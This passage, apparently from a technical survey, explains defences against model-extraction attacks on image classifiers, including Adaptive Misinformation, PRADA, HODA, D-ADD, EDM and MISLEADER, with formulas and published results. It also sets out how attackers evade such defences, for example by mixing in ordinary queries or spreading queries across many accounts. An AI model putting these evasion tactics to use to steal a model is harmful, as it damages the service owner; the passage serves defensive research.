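- For a teapot, the victim's answer is (0.40, 0.35, 0.25). The exponent is −200, so $\alpha$ is practically 1 and the customer gets the misinformation model's answer, say (0.05, 0.15, 0.80).

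With $\nu$ this large, the formula works almost like a switch, because $\alpha$ lies between 0.01 and 0.99 only if the top probability is within 0.005 of the threshold. A birdwatcher whose blurry photo of a sparrow gets a top probability of 0.55 also receives misinformation.

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested Adaptive Misinformation on four image classifiers against KnockoffNets with 50,000 queries, and it beat MAD on all of them. The difference was largest for the flower classifier. With the victim's accuracy at 91.1% under either defence, the clone reached 63.6% against MAD and 14.3% against Adaptive Misinformation. Guessing would score about 6%. However, the undefended victim was 98.2% accurate, so this setting lowered accuracy for honest customers by seven points. At settings that lowered it by less than half a point, the defence reduced clone accuracy by up to 40%.

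The paper attributes Adaptive Misinformation's advantage over MAD to how much less its altered answers reveal. MAD mixes misleading information into the true answer, so the altered answer remains correlated with it, whereas Adaptive Misinformation replaces the true answer. Discarding the probabilities and training on hard labels therefore doesn't help the attacker much, and in the paper's KnockoffNets tests the hard-label clones did worse than the soft-label ones. Against JBDA, the defence was about as good as MAD or slightly better.

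An attacker who knows the defence could keep only the most confident answers, since those are more likely to come from the real model. Kariyappa and Qureshi argue that few of the attacker's pictures would get such answers, so the attack would need many more queries. They also suggest making the top probabilities of the real model and the misinformation model look alike, by flattening the real model's answers or sharpening the misinformation model's. They don't report an experiment on either point.

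### How well can a detector judge a single picture?

Adaptive Misinformation depends on the top probability, which can be a poor signal. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* compares this signal with a detector, a separate network that sorts queries into familiar and unfamiliar before they reach the victim. The detector uses a ResNet-101 already trained on ImageNet, with every layer frozen except the last, which is trained to separate the company's training pictures from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. The test used the victim's test pictures as honest queries and 10,000 other ImageNet photographs as KnockoffNets queries. The last column gives the result for a plain threshold on the top probability, without outlier exposure. All figures are percentages.

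| Victim's task | Attack pictures caught by the detector | Honest pictures it let through | Attack pictures caught by top probability, letting 95% of honest ones through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 63 | 56 | 13 |
| 200 bird species | 93 | 93 | 39 |
| 5 grades of eye disease | 99 | 99 | 5 |
| 43 traffic signs | 99 | 99 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96 | 96 | 33 |

For eye disease, the top probability works no better than chance, flagging 5% of the attacker's pictures and 5% of the honest ones. This agrees with the earlier finding that an eye-disease classifier gave confident answers whatever the picture.

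The trained detector does much better, but the test favours it, because its examples of unfamiliar pictures came from the same collection as the attacker's. In *HODA*, Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022) call it unrealistic to assume that a defender has such examples. This advantage may matter less than they think, since the detector did almost as well when the attacker switched to OpenImages. Both are general photograph collections, though, and an attacker with pictures of mammals or garden plants might be harder to detect. For CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, the high scores may also be because the detector could recognise these tiny pictures partly by the blur from enlarging them.

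The detector failed on the 256 kinds of object. Many of these objects also appear in ImageNet, so the attacker's pictures differ little from the training data. The approach generally suits a narrow service better than a broad one. Even for birds, the detector lets through 93% of honest users' pictures, so about one in fourteen gets a refusal or a wrong answer.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SAME*, avoid collecting unfamiliar pictures at all. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it, on the victim's training data. During training, a mask hides parts of each picture, so the network must learn what such pictures usually look like. It should then rebuild a bird well and a teapot badly. This works less well against JBDA, whose queries start from real training pictures and change them only slightly. Xie and colleagues therefore train an auxiliary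 copy of the victim, $A$, to give the victim's answers when it receives the rebuilt pictures. If $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version of $x$, the score is

$$S(x) = \beta\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + (1-\beta)\,\|V(x) - A(\hat{x})\|^2$$

where $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. A query is suspicious if the autoencoder rebuilds it badly or if the two classifiers disagree about it.

On handwritten digits, where the attacker used a different set of handwritten digits, SAME flagged only 1.3% of honest queries when it caught 95% of KnockoffNets queries. On CIFAR-10, where the attacker used CIFAR-100, it flagged 44% of honest queries at the same detection rate. Outlier exposure flagged 61%, so SAME is an improvement, but a company could not refuse nearly half of its customers' pictures. False alarms are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. When only 1% of the CIFAR-10 queries came from an attacker,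 precision averaged about 51% across thresholds, so roughly half of the flagged queries were honest.

A mild response makes such errors less harmful. Xie and colleagues suggest making the customer's computer solve a puzzle before it gets the answer, with harder puzzles for higher scores. An honest customer who sends a strange picture then waits a little longer, but an attacker who sends tens of thousands has to spend computing time on every one.

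### Watching an account's queries

A weak signal becomes much stronger when a detector adds it up over many queries. On CIFAR-10, SAME could flag 95% of the attacker's pictures while also flagging 44% of those from honest users. At those rates, it should flag about 44 ± 5 of every 100 pictures from an honest account and 95 ± 2 of every 100 from an attacker. An alarm set at 70 flags would almost never be wrong. This calculation assumes that errors on different pictures are independent, which is doubtful for a customer whose camera makes every photograph look odd.

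#### PRADA

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) compares an account's pictures with each other and needs no information about the victim's training data. For each new query, the detector computes the distance to the nearest earlier query that received the same top class. Distances between random points in a box are roughly normally distributed, so Juuti and colleagues expect an honest customer's distances to be as well.

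JBDA produces a different pattern. A handwritten digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and each moves by 0.1, so the altered picture lies $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$ from its original (a little less if some pixels hit black or white). The same distance keeps recurring and produces a spike. To measure the departure from a normal distribution, PRADA uses the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, d_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (d_i - \bar{d})^2}$$

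Here $d_{(1)}, \dots, d_{(n)}$ are the distances in increasing order, $\bar{d}$ is their mean, and the constants $a_i$ are calculated from the order statistics of a normal sample. $W$ is close to 1 for normal data. After collecting 100 distances, the detector raises an alarm whenever $W$ falls below a threshold.

Juuti and colleagues detected the JBDA attack after 120 queries on digits and 430 on traffic signs, almost as soon as the attacker ran out of seed pictures and began sending altered ones. The detection thresholds they used caused no false alarms for simulated honest customers. JBRAND, their own variant of JBDA, alters pictures in larger steps and escaped detection on traffic signs. A stricter threshold detected it after 440 queries, but also caused many false alarms when a car photographed the same sign repeatedly as it approached, which is an ordinary use of such a model.

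PRADA can detect almost no sign of KnockoffNets, because the attack's queries, like those of a simulated honest customer, are natural images drawn at random from one collection.

#### HODA

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues instead measure how hard each picture is for the victim. The company saves copies of the victim at several points during training, such as after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 passes over the data, and numbers them 0 to 4. A picture's *hardness* is the number of the first copy whose top class matches that of every later copy. If all five copies answer "house sparrow", the hardness is 0. If they answer finch, house sparrow, tree sparrow, house sparrow, house sparrow, it is 3. The company can compute hardness without knowing the picture's correct class.

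For most pictures that resemble its training data, a victim model's predicted label stops changing early in training. In Sadeghzadeh and colleagues' tests, very few of the queries from the JBDA and KnockoffNets attacks were easy in this sense.

HODA counts how many of an account's queries have each hardness and compares the counts with those for typical in-distribution pictures. The *Pearson distance* between two sets of counts $X$ and $Y$ is one minus their correlation:

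$$PD(X, Y) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y)}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_Y}$$

Suppose 100 typical bird photographs have the counts (60, 15, 10, 8, 7). An honest customer's counts of (55, 20, 10, 5, 10) are at a distance of 0.01 from these, and a rival's counts of (10, 10, 15, 25, 40) are at a distance of 1.54. HODA's threshold for its bird classifier was 0.087 with five copies and 100 queries. To set a threshold, the company draws 40,000 random batches of in-distribution pictures and uses the largest distance among them, so it needs no examples of attacks.

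Sadeghzadeh and colleagues compared HODA with PRADA by simulating 10,000 honest accounts and 10,000 attackers for each attack. The table gives the percentage of accounts that triggered an alarm.

| Victim | Detector | Queries per account | Honest accounts | JBDA | KnockoffNets (CIFAR) | KnockoffNets (TinyImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PRADA | 500 | 0.05 | 96.7 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
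| CIFAR-10 | HODA, 5 copies | 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 93.8 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | HODA, 11 copies | 100 | 0.02 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | PRADA | 1,000 | 0.03 | 67.3 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | HODA, 5 copies | 100 | 0.02 | 100 | 97.1 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | HODA, 11 copies | 100 | 0.02 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On CIFAR-100, the KnockoffNets queries fitted a normal distribution better than the honest ones did, so any PRADA threshold that flagged the attack would also have flagged honest users. HODA also detected every attacker who queried a bird classifier with ImageNet photographs, again after 100 queries.

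If the company closes an account at that point, the attacker has very little to train on. A clone trained on 100 KnockoffNets queries reached 17.1% on CIFAR-10 and 2.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 79.9% and 51.1% after 50,000 queries. HODA also stores only 5 or 11 numbers per customer, while PRADA had to store about 471 pictures for an account that had sent 500. But HODA runs every query through 5 or 11 models. The models can run in parallel, so customers don't wait longer, but the company pays for the extra computation.

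### D-ADD

D-ADD also pools an account's queries, and it poisons the answers to suspicious ones instead of closing the account. *D-ADD* gives a good reason for pooling: some pictures from honest users differ more from the training data than some attack pictures do, so a detector that judges each picture alone will confuse the two.

The detector works with the victim's internal features, the numbers that the network computes from a picture before choosing a class. It goes through these steps:

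1. Before deployment, the company computes the mean and covariance of the features for each class in its training data. These describe what house sparrows, for instance, normally look like to the victim.
2. For each account, the service keeps a sliding window with the features and predicted classes of the latest queries.
3. When new pictures arrive, the detector adds them to the window and groups everything by predicted class.
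4. It computes the mean and covariance for each group and measures how far they lie from the stored ones. A weighted sum over the classes gives the score.
5. If the score is too high, the service returns a randomly chosen label. Otherwise it returns the victim's answer.

Any one of the rival's teapot images may fall near some species by chance, but a group of teapots, lamps and bicycles that the victim classifies as house sparrows should have a different mean and spread from real house sparrows. The method needs no further training and no examples of attacks, and the company can add it to an existing model or remove it later. It also works for services that return only hard labels, which most output perturbations can't protect.

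A random label doesn't depend on the picture, so an attacker can't recover anything by averaging repeated answers. But if the service draws a new label each time, an attacker who repeats a query could get two different answers and infer that the account is under suspicion. The service could avoid this by deriving the label from the picture, as with the noise described earlier.

*D-ADD* assumes that honest queries are, on the whole, more similar to the training data than the attacker's queries are, and that the victim model's features reflect the difference. Some attack queries can still be in-distribution. The method also adjusts for honest customers whose pictures all differ from the training data in a similar way, perhaps because they use a different camera. Its assumption about accounts is more demanding. The company must know which account sent each query, and the window can only build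 up evidence if the attacker keeps using the same account.

### Do the attacker's queries have to look unusual?

All of these detectors except PRADA compare queries with the company's own idea of normal pictures, which honest customers' pictures may not match. In most of the experiments, the simulated honest customers send pictures from the victim's test set, which resemble the training data far more closely than real customers' photographs would. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues also simulated customers who query the CIFAR-10 classifier with pictures from STL10, a different collection, keeping only subjects that the classifier knows. HODA's false alarms rose from 0.02% to 5.27% of accounts, or from 2 to 527 in every 10,000.

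Raising the threshold eliminated almost all the false alarms and barely affected the detection of attacks. A company that has samples of its customers' real queries can therefore fix the problem this way. A new service doesn't have these samples yet, and if it collects them from live traffic, they may include the attacker's queries.

The rival can also make its queries look more normal by mixing in ordinary pictures. PRADA checks only the distances between queries, and when *D-ADD* tested it on CIFAR-100 queries with up to 30% CIFAR-10 pictures mixed in, those distances still looked close to normal. Juuti and colleagues considered a JBDA attacker who knows PRADA's threshold and adds dummy queries to restore a normal distribution. On digits, 1,600 useful queries needed 14,274 dummies, and across all their attacks the dummies added three to ten times the original number of queries. These figures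 are lower bounds, because Juuti and colleagues calculated the distances needed without producing the pictures, and several simple ways of producing them failed.

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues gave their attacker 1,000 in-distribution pictures to mix in, with repeats if necessary. HODA still caught most attackers if it watched each account for longer, but KnockoffNets on CIFAR-10 with 90% ordinary pictures often escaped even after 4,000 queries. In the pooling example above, mixing in 90% ordinary pictures lowers the share of flagged queries from 95% to about 49%, against 44% for an honest account. Longer observation helps because that gap is only one standard deviation after 100 queries but more than six after 4,000.

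At that ratio, 50,000 useful queries require 500,000 in total, which is expensive if the company charges for each query. The attacker still gains something from the ordinary pictures, because the victim model labels them too. An attacker with plenty of in-distribution pictures doesn't need to mix queries, and *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* states that its detector would then do no better than chance.

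Using several accounts is probably the easiest way around detectors that pool queries. If HODA raises an alarm after 100 queries from one account, an attacker needs 500 accounts to send 50,000. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues argue that this greatly increases the cost, because each account needs an email address or phone number. Their argument looks weak because the campaign against Claude mentioned earlier used far more accounts than that. Detectors that judge each picture separately don't have this problem, because their result doesn't depend on who sent the query.

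A company can also try to link an attacker's accounts. *FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) measures how far each query's features lie from those of typical training pictures at several layers of the victim model. It found that queries from the same attack strategy deviate in similar ways, even across different accounts, and used this similarity to identify accounts that work together, with a reported accuracy above 91%. Because attackers are rare, the company would probably need other evidence, such as shared payment details, before closing accounts. Giving linked accounts worse answers instead would do less harm to each customer linked by mistake, but those customers might not find out that their answers were wrong.

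## Does it help to answer with several different models?

*Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2021) proposes a defence that, unlike a detector, doesn't have to decide which queries or accounts are suspicious. Ensemble of Diverse Models (EDM) replaces the victim model with several models that give the same answers for familiar pictures but different answers for unfamiliar ones. The picture determines which model answers. EDM treats every account alike, so an attacker gains nothing by opening more of them.

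EDM exploits the standard attacks' reliance on similar pictures getting similar answers. That consistency lets a clone learn a smooth pattern from pictures of teapots and lamps and extend it to birds. If the answers vary sharply between similar pictures, the clone has no such pattern to learn.

### How the members learn to disagree

The company trains all $N$ members together, on labelled pictures $x$ of species $s$ from its own data and on unlabelled, unrelated pictures $\tilde{x}$. The loss is the average over both kinds of picture of

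$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log f_{i,s}(x) \;+\; \lambda \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(f_a(\tilde{x}), f_b(\tilde{x}))\big)$$

Here $f_i$ is member $i$'s answer and $f_{i,s}$ is its probability for the correct species. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which trains every member to identify birds accurately. The second term, the *diversity loss*, compares every pair of members' answers to an unrelated picture. The cosine is 1 if the two answers are proportional and 0 if they put their probability on entirely different species. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much disagreement matters compared with accuracy.

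Suppose there are three species and two members. For a teapot, ordinary training might produce outputs of (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and (0.45, 0.35, 0.20), which have a cosine of 0.99. Training with the diversity loss might produce (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) and (0.10, 0.80, 0.10), which have a cosine of 0.26.

All the cosines can reach 0 only if no two members share a species, which takes at least as many classes as members. Five members can't all disagree about a two-class problem. (Kariyappa and colleagues write that the diversity loss can fall to 0. With five members there are ten pairs, so by their own formula it can't fall below $\log 10$, or about 2.3. This doesn't affect the method.)

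As with outlier exposure, the company has to guess which unrelated pictures to train on. Kariyappa and colleagues found that the members also disagreed about the attacker's pictures, which came from other datasets. The test was rather easy for two of their five victims, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, because the company trained on Tiny Images, the collection from which both CIFAR datasets were drawn. Its unrelated pictures were therefore very similar to the attacker's. The digit and clothing victims are a better test, because the company trained on handwritten Japanese characters while the attacker sent clothing to the digit victim and digits to the clothing victim.

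### How the picture selects the member

EDM computes a *hash* of each picture, a number that depends only on the picture, and uses it to choose which member answers. If EDM chose a member at random for each query, an attacker could repeat the query and average the answers.

An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely when one pixel changes, so the rival could reach every member with copies that look identical. Kariyappa and colleagues want a hash that survives cropping, rotation and changes of contrast. They use a small secret classifier, trained on an unrelated task, because a classifier tends to give the same top class for slightly different versions of a picture. If $k$ is the secret classifier's top class (counting from 0), $p$ is its probability, and $M$ is the number of classes, then

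$$H(x) = m k + \left\lfloor \frac{Mp - 1}{M - 1}\, m \right\rfloor, \qquad \text{member} = 1 + (H(x) \bmod N)$$

The brackets mean rounding down. The paper sets $M = 10$ and $m = 2$, which splits each of the ten classes into a less confident half and a more confident half.

For the flower classifier, the secret task was recognising house numbers. Suppose the secret classifier labels a photograph of a tulip as a 7, with a probability of 0.8. The hash is then $14 + 1 = 15$, and with five members the photograph goes to member 1. If the probability were 0.4, the hash would be 14 and the photograph would go to member 5. A rival without the secret classifier can't easily predict this arbitrary number.

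The next table returns to the invented bird example with two members, A and B.

| Picture | A's answer | B's answer | Selected member | Returned answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sparrow | (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) | (0.88, 0.08, 0.04) | B | (0.88, 0.08, 0.04) |
| White teapot | (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | (0.10, 0.80, 0.10) | A | (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) |
| Blue teapot | (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | (0.10, 0.80, 0.10) | B | (0.10, 0.80, 0.10) |

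The birdwatcher gets nearly the same answer from either member. The rival gets the first species for one teapot and the second species for the other, and nothing about the teapots explains the difference. To fit both answers, the clone would have to learn the secret hash as well as the birds. If it can't, it minimizes its cross-entropy loss by predicting the average, (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), which doesn't distinguish the first two species.

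### How well does EDM work?

Kariyappa and colleagues used an ensemble of five models, allowed the attacker up to 50,000 queries, and gave the clone the victim's architecture. The defended victims' accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of that of the undefended victims. The table shows the accuracy of KnockoffNets clones in per cent. An "ordinary ensemble" is five models with the same hash but without the diversity loss. In the last column, the attacker averages the answers to five heavily altered copies of each picture.

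| Victim, and attacker's pictures | No defence, soft labels | No defence, hard labels | Ordinary ensemble | EDM, soft labels | EDM, hard labels | EDM, averaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, queried with clothing | 90.18 | 61.20 | 88.04 | 51.34 | 41.25 | 72.00 |
| Clothing, queried with digits | 34.76 | 28.60 | 30.11 | 15.28 | 15.64 | 15.02 |
| CIFAR-10, queried with CIFAR-100 | 85.39 | 73.64 | 84.25 | 68.50 | 54.98 | 63.89 |
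| CIFAR-100, queried with CIFAR-10 | 53.04 | 28.50 | 50.44 | 41.16 | 24.69 | 50.98 |
| 17 flowers, queried with indoor scenes | 69.85 | 56.25 | 54.78 | 30.15 | 28.68 | 54.78 |

EDM lowered the soft-label clone's accuracy by 12 to 40 points. Most of this drop came from the diversity loss, since an ordinary ensemble lowered accuracy by 5 points or less except on flowers.

On CIFAR-100, returning only hard labels, without probabilities, was a better defence than EDM. The attacker's clone reached 28.50% accuracy with hard labels, against 41.16% for EDM with probabilities. On the other four tasks, EDM did better than hard labels alone, and the two defences can be combined.

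The averaging attack is a version of the smoothing attack described earlier and uses five queries per picture instead of one. It regained about half of the attacker's lost accuracy on digits, 62% on flowers and 83% on CIFAR-100, where the clone's accuracy was only two points lower than against an undefended model. Averaging didn't help on CIFAR-10 or clothing. Kariyappa and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the hash, which sends most altered copies to the same member, and to the alterations, which can change a member's answer.

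They also consider an attacker who tries to collect the answers of a single member, and argue, without testing it, that the secret hash prevents this. An attacker could train five clones at once and assign each stored answer to the clone that fits it best, without knowing the hash or making extra queries. This might not work, but each member is a good bird classifier on its own, so the attacker would only need to separate out one.

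EDM relies on disagreement between its models, and JBDA causes little of it because its queries are altered copies of in-distribution pictures. With soft labels, EDM cut the JBDA clone's accuracy from 88.48% to 79.04% on digits and from 73.28% to 72.34% on clothing. On the other three tasks, accuracy changed by less than half a point, but those clones were useless anyway (22% at best).

At equal accuracy for honest users, EDM left the KnockoffNets attacker with a worse clone than Adaptive Misinformation did on four of the five tasks. The exception was flowers, where the clone reached 30.15% accuracy against EDM and 27.2% against Adaptive Misinformation. Unlike Adaptive Misinformation, EDM doesn't let a company get more protection by giving up more accuracy, because raising $\lambda$ soon makes the members disagree as much as they can.

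A later test of EDM was much less favourable. *Model-Guardian* (2025), which proposes a competing defence, ran seven attacks against EDM on each of three victim models. EDM lowered clone accuracy by 0.6 to 7.3 points, and the strongest CIFAR-10 clone still reached 89.32%, compared with 94.02% without a defence. On ImageNet, EDM lowered the victim's own accuracy by 1.86 points, a larger drop than it caused in four of the seven clones.

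#### What it costs

Training takes $N$ times as much computation and storing the members takes $N$ times as much memory, with $N = 5$ here. Answering a query takes little extra computation, because only one member runs. For CIFAR-10, the secret classifier added about 2.5%. Kariyappa and colleagues point out that a large service already runs copies of its model on many machines. Such a service could avoid the extra memory by putting a different member on each machine and sending each picture to the right one. A company with a single machine would still need the extra memory.

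As with detectors, honest customers who send unusual pictures may also be harmed. If the ensemble's members disagree about a birdwatcher's photograph, the hash determines which species the birdwatcher is given. *D-ADD* lists EDM among the defences that have no way of handling such a shift in customers' inputs.

Disagreement between models can also help detect suspicious queries. *DiMEx* proposes a main model with several smaller ones, each trained on part of the data. It scores each query by the fraction of smaller models that choose the main model's top class, and treats a low score as suspicious. Unlike EDM, this requires the company to run every model on every query. *DiMEx* mentions dividing the data by class, but a small model that has never seen a house sparrow can't recognise one, so honest users' pictures would get low scores too.

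### MISLEADER

EDM helps only if the rival's pictures look unfamiliar to its members. Cheng and colleagues, who doubt that this will be the case, designed MISLEADER to work without that assumption. The company no longer deploys the victim model $V$ but a substitute $D$, which should answer like $V$ for honest customers and be hard to copy. In the notation used earlier, the objective is

$$\min_{D}\,\max_{C}\; \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[\mathcal{L}(D(x), V(x))\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[\mathcal{L}(C(x), D(x))\big] \Big\}$$

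The first term is small when $D$ agrees with $V$ on honest customers' pictures. The second contains the negative of the clone's loss on the attacker's queries, so maximising over $C$ finds the best clone, and minimising over $D$ chooses a substitute for which even the best clone does badly.

The company can't draw pictures from $Q$, so MISLEADER uses augmented copies of the company's own training pictures. Augmentation is the common practice of altering training pictures, for example by cropping or flipping them.

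Solving the inner problem exactly would mean training a complete clone after every small change to $D$. The algorithm alternates between two updates instead:

1. A simulated clone learns to match $D$'s current answers to the augmented pictures.
2. $D$ learns to match $V$, and at the same time to move its answers to the augmented pictures away from the simulated clone's.

To keep $D$ close to $V$, Cheng and colleagues use a *distillation loss*. Distillation is the technique of training one model on another's answers, so the company is making a clone of its own model. In the usual version, both models' logits $z$ are first divided by a temperature $\tau$:

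$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Logits of (4, 2, 0) give the probabilities (0.87, 0.12, 0.02) at a temperature of 1 and (0.51, 0.31, 0.19) at a temperature of 4. The higher temperature gives the small probabilities more weight, so $D$ learns which species $V$ treats as similar.

MISLEADER distils three such substitutes with different architectures and returns the average of their answers. EDM does almost the opposite and hides the average, because an attacker could learn from it. MISLEADER's protection therefore has to come from how each substitute was trained and from the mix of architectures, not from contradictory labels. MISLEADER has to run all three networks for every query.

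The simulated clone is a weaker opponent than a real rival. It trains alongside $D$, and $D$ learns to evade that particular clone. The rival starts after $D$ is fixed and can try any number of architectures and training methods on the same stored answers.

#### What the theory proves

Theorem 1 in *MISLEADER* bounds the gap between the objective's value on the company's finite set of pictures (the measured risk) and its average value over all the pictures that could occur (the true risk). The theorem assumes the attacker's queries follow the training distribution.

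Such bounds are useful because a model can do well on its training pictures by luck or memorisation. For one fixed pair of models and a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the average loss measured on 50,000 independent pictures is within about 0.006 of the true average with 95% probability. The margin must be wider if the models were trained on those pictures.

None of this bounds the clone's accuracy. A small gap means that the company's measurement of the objective is reliable, but a defence that does nothing could have an equally small gap. The clone's loss is also an imperfect guide to its accuracy. Cross-entropy includes the entropy of $D$'s own answers, so if $D$ answers (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) instead of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), a perfect copy's loss rises from 0.80 to 1.03 even though the copy still matches $D$ exactly. If the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a perfect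 copy has a loss of zero whatever $D$ answers.

The theorem assumes that the rival's pictures follow the victim's distribution, which is also the hardest case to defend. $D$ must answer most of these pictures correctly, because they look like honest customers' pictures. If $D$ is 78% accurate and the clone agrees with it on 95% of such pictures, the clone is at least 73% accurate. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Isolation and Induction*, call stealing "generally inevitable" when the two distributions are close enough and the query budget is sufficient. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) cites theoretical work by Chandrasekaran and colleagues that reaches a similar conclusion even for hard labels and randomised defences.

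#### Does MISLEADER need unfamiliar queries?

In one sense it clearly doesn't. The company doesn't need a collection of unrelated pictures or a detector, and the algorithm doesn't sort queries into familiar and unfamiliar.

The protection may not survive when the rival sends ordinary bird photographs. $D$ could still distort the small probabilities, but the rival can discard those. $D$ could also be hard to learn from a limited number of answers, or hard for a network with a different architecture to learn. Either difficulty would slow the rival down but not stop it, and only an experiment can show how much.

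A convincing test would give the attacker unlabelled pictures from the victim's distribution that the company didn't train on, and train new clones after fixing $D$. It would compare clones of $D$ and $V$ for soft and hard labels, at several query budgets, and with architectures both inside and outside the ensemble. It would also vary the share of in-distribution pictures from none to all. If MISLEADER works without unfamiliar queries, clones of $D$ should stay well below clones of $V$ even when every query is in-distribution. Cheng and colleagues' KnockoffNets results can't show whether this happens, because that attacker queries with surrogate datasets.

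#### Does the clone's architecture matter?

To justify mixing architectures, Cheng and colleagues distilled defence models with different architectures and attacked each with clones of different architectures. The clones did best when their architecture matched the defence model's. No single architecture matches an average of three, so an attacker who uses only one should always be at some disadvantage.

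The experiment used a data-free attack, in which a generator produces queries with the help of the current clone. Changing the clone's architecture therefore changes both the queries and what the clone learns from them. A KnockoffNets attacker who selects pictures at random sends the same photographs regardless of the clone's architecture, and didn't need to match the architecture of the undefended victims described earlier. A matching architecture may therefore be less of an advantage to an attacker with real pictures. That attacker can also train three different networks on the stored answers and average their outputs, which takes more computation but no extra queries.

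## Can one model be trained to answer unfamiliar queries badly?

EDM and MISLEADER need several networks. Other defences try to get a similar effect from one network by training it to answer bird queries well and to give answers to all other queries that are of little use for training a clone. The company doesn't have to label any query or account as suspicious. Guo and colleagues think this should be possible because neural networks have far more parameters than a single task requires, leaving room to learn a second behaviour.

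### Isolation and Induction

Isolation and Induction (InI), a 2023 defence by Guo and colleagues, tries to turn the clone's training steps away from their true direction, as MAD does. MAD has to do this for every query, but InI does it once, during training, so that the victim's ordinary answers already mislead the clone. To do this, the company includes in the training a stand-in clone $C$ whose parameters it can see.

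*Gradient isolation* uses the company's own labelled pictures. If $e_s$ is the correct answer for a picture of species $s$ (all the probability on $s$) and $G$ is the matrix of directions used by MAD, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{iso}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,s)\sim P}\big[\cos\big(G^\top V(x),\; G^\top e_s\big)\big]$$

The cosine is close to 1 when learning from the victim's answer would move the clone in the same direction as learning from the correct label. The company trains the victim to lower the cosine.

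In the earlier example with three arrows at 0°, 120° and 240°, suppose the picture shows the first species. The answer (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) turns the clone's step by 9°, a cosine of 0.99. The answer (0.6, 0.4, 0) turns it by 41°, a cosine of 0.76, and the customer still gets the right species. The step can't turn by more than 60° here unless another species gets the highest probability. On familiar pictures, isolation can therefore slow the clone's training but probably not reverse it, and a rival who keeps only the top class avoids the effect. Whether isolation also spoils the answers for teapots depends on how the victim generalises, because its loss is computed only on the company's own pictures.

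*Adversary induction* covers the unfamiliar pictures. The company takes a dataset from some other task, with distribution $O$, and trains the victim to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ind}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ig}} + \beta\,\big\|\nabla_{\theta_C}\mathcal{L}_{\text{ig}}\big\|, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ig}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim O}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(C(x), V(x)\big)\big]$$

An attacker normally reduces the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ig}}$ by changing the clone, but InI reduces it by changing the victim. If the stand-in clone answers (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) for a teapot, the victim learns to give the same answer, and the clone then has nothing to learn from the teapot. The second term directly penalises the length of the clone's next training step.

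MISLEADER does the opposite by training its substitute model to move away from the simulated clone's answers. It aims to make its answers hard for a clone to learn from, whereas InI tries to make them uninformative.

The rival's real clone will start with different parameters from the stand-in, so it will learn something from the victim's answer to the teapot. But it will learn to behave like the stand-in on teapots, which may be of little use for recognising birds.

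The full loss adds the two terms to the usual cross-entropy on the company's labelled pictures. Guo and colleagues found that the terms often pull the parameters in conflicting directions. This is to be expected, since accuracy requires the probability to go to the correct species and isolation benefits when some of it goes elsewhere. They use an existing method, PCGrad, which removes from one gradient $g_i$ the part that works against another gradient $g_j$:

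$$g_i \;\leftarrow\; g_i - \frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\,g_j$$

For example, if $g_i = (1, 0)$ and $g_j = (-1, 1)$, the result is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which is at right angles to $g_j$.

The two parts work much better together than separately. Against a soft-label KnockoffNets attack on CIFAR-10, isolation alone lowered the clone's accuracy by 4.3 points and induction alone by 1.2, but the combination lowered it by 10.0. Without the penalty on the length of the clone's step, the combination lowered accuracy by only 5.0 points. Matching the stand-in's answers therefore seems to contribute little by itself.

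InI lowered the victim's accuracy by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on CIFAR-100. It adds no computation when the model answers a query. In Guo and colleagues' timing test, MAD, Adaptive Misinformation and EDM took 2 to 25 times as long. EDM was slower than its design requires because its published code runs every member of the ensemble when pictures arrive in batches.

### MeCo

In *Defending against Data-Free Model Extraction by Distributionally Robust Defensive Training*, Wang, Shen and colleagues propose MeCo (also from 2023), a defence that adds a small random change to every query picture before the victim processes it, rather than altering the answers directly. A small network $h$ computes the change from the picture $x$ and a fresh random draw $\epsilon$, and the customer receives $V(x + h(x,\epsilon))$.

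Random changes would normally make the victim less accurate, so the company trains the victim and $h$ together. The training is *distributionally robust*, which means that it prepares for the worst case among all distributions close to the training data, where ordinary training considers only the training data:

$$\min_{V,\,h}\;\max_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,s)\sim\mu}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(V(x+h(x,\epsilon)),\,s\big)\big]$$

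$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,P)\le\beta, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big\|V(x+h(x,\epsilon))-V(x)\big\|_1\le\tau$$

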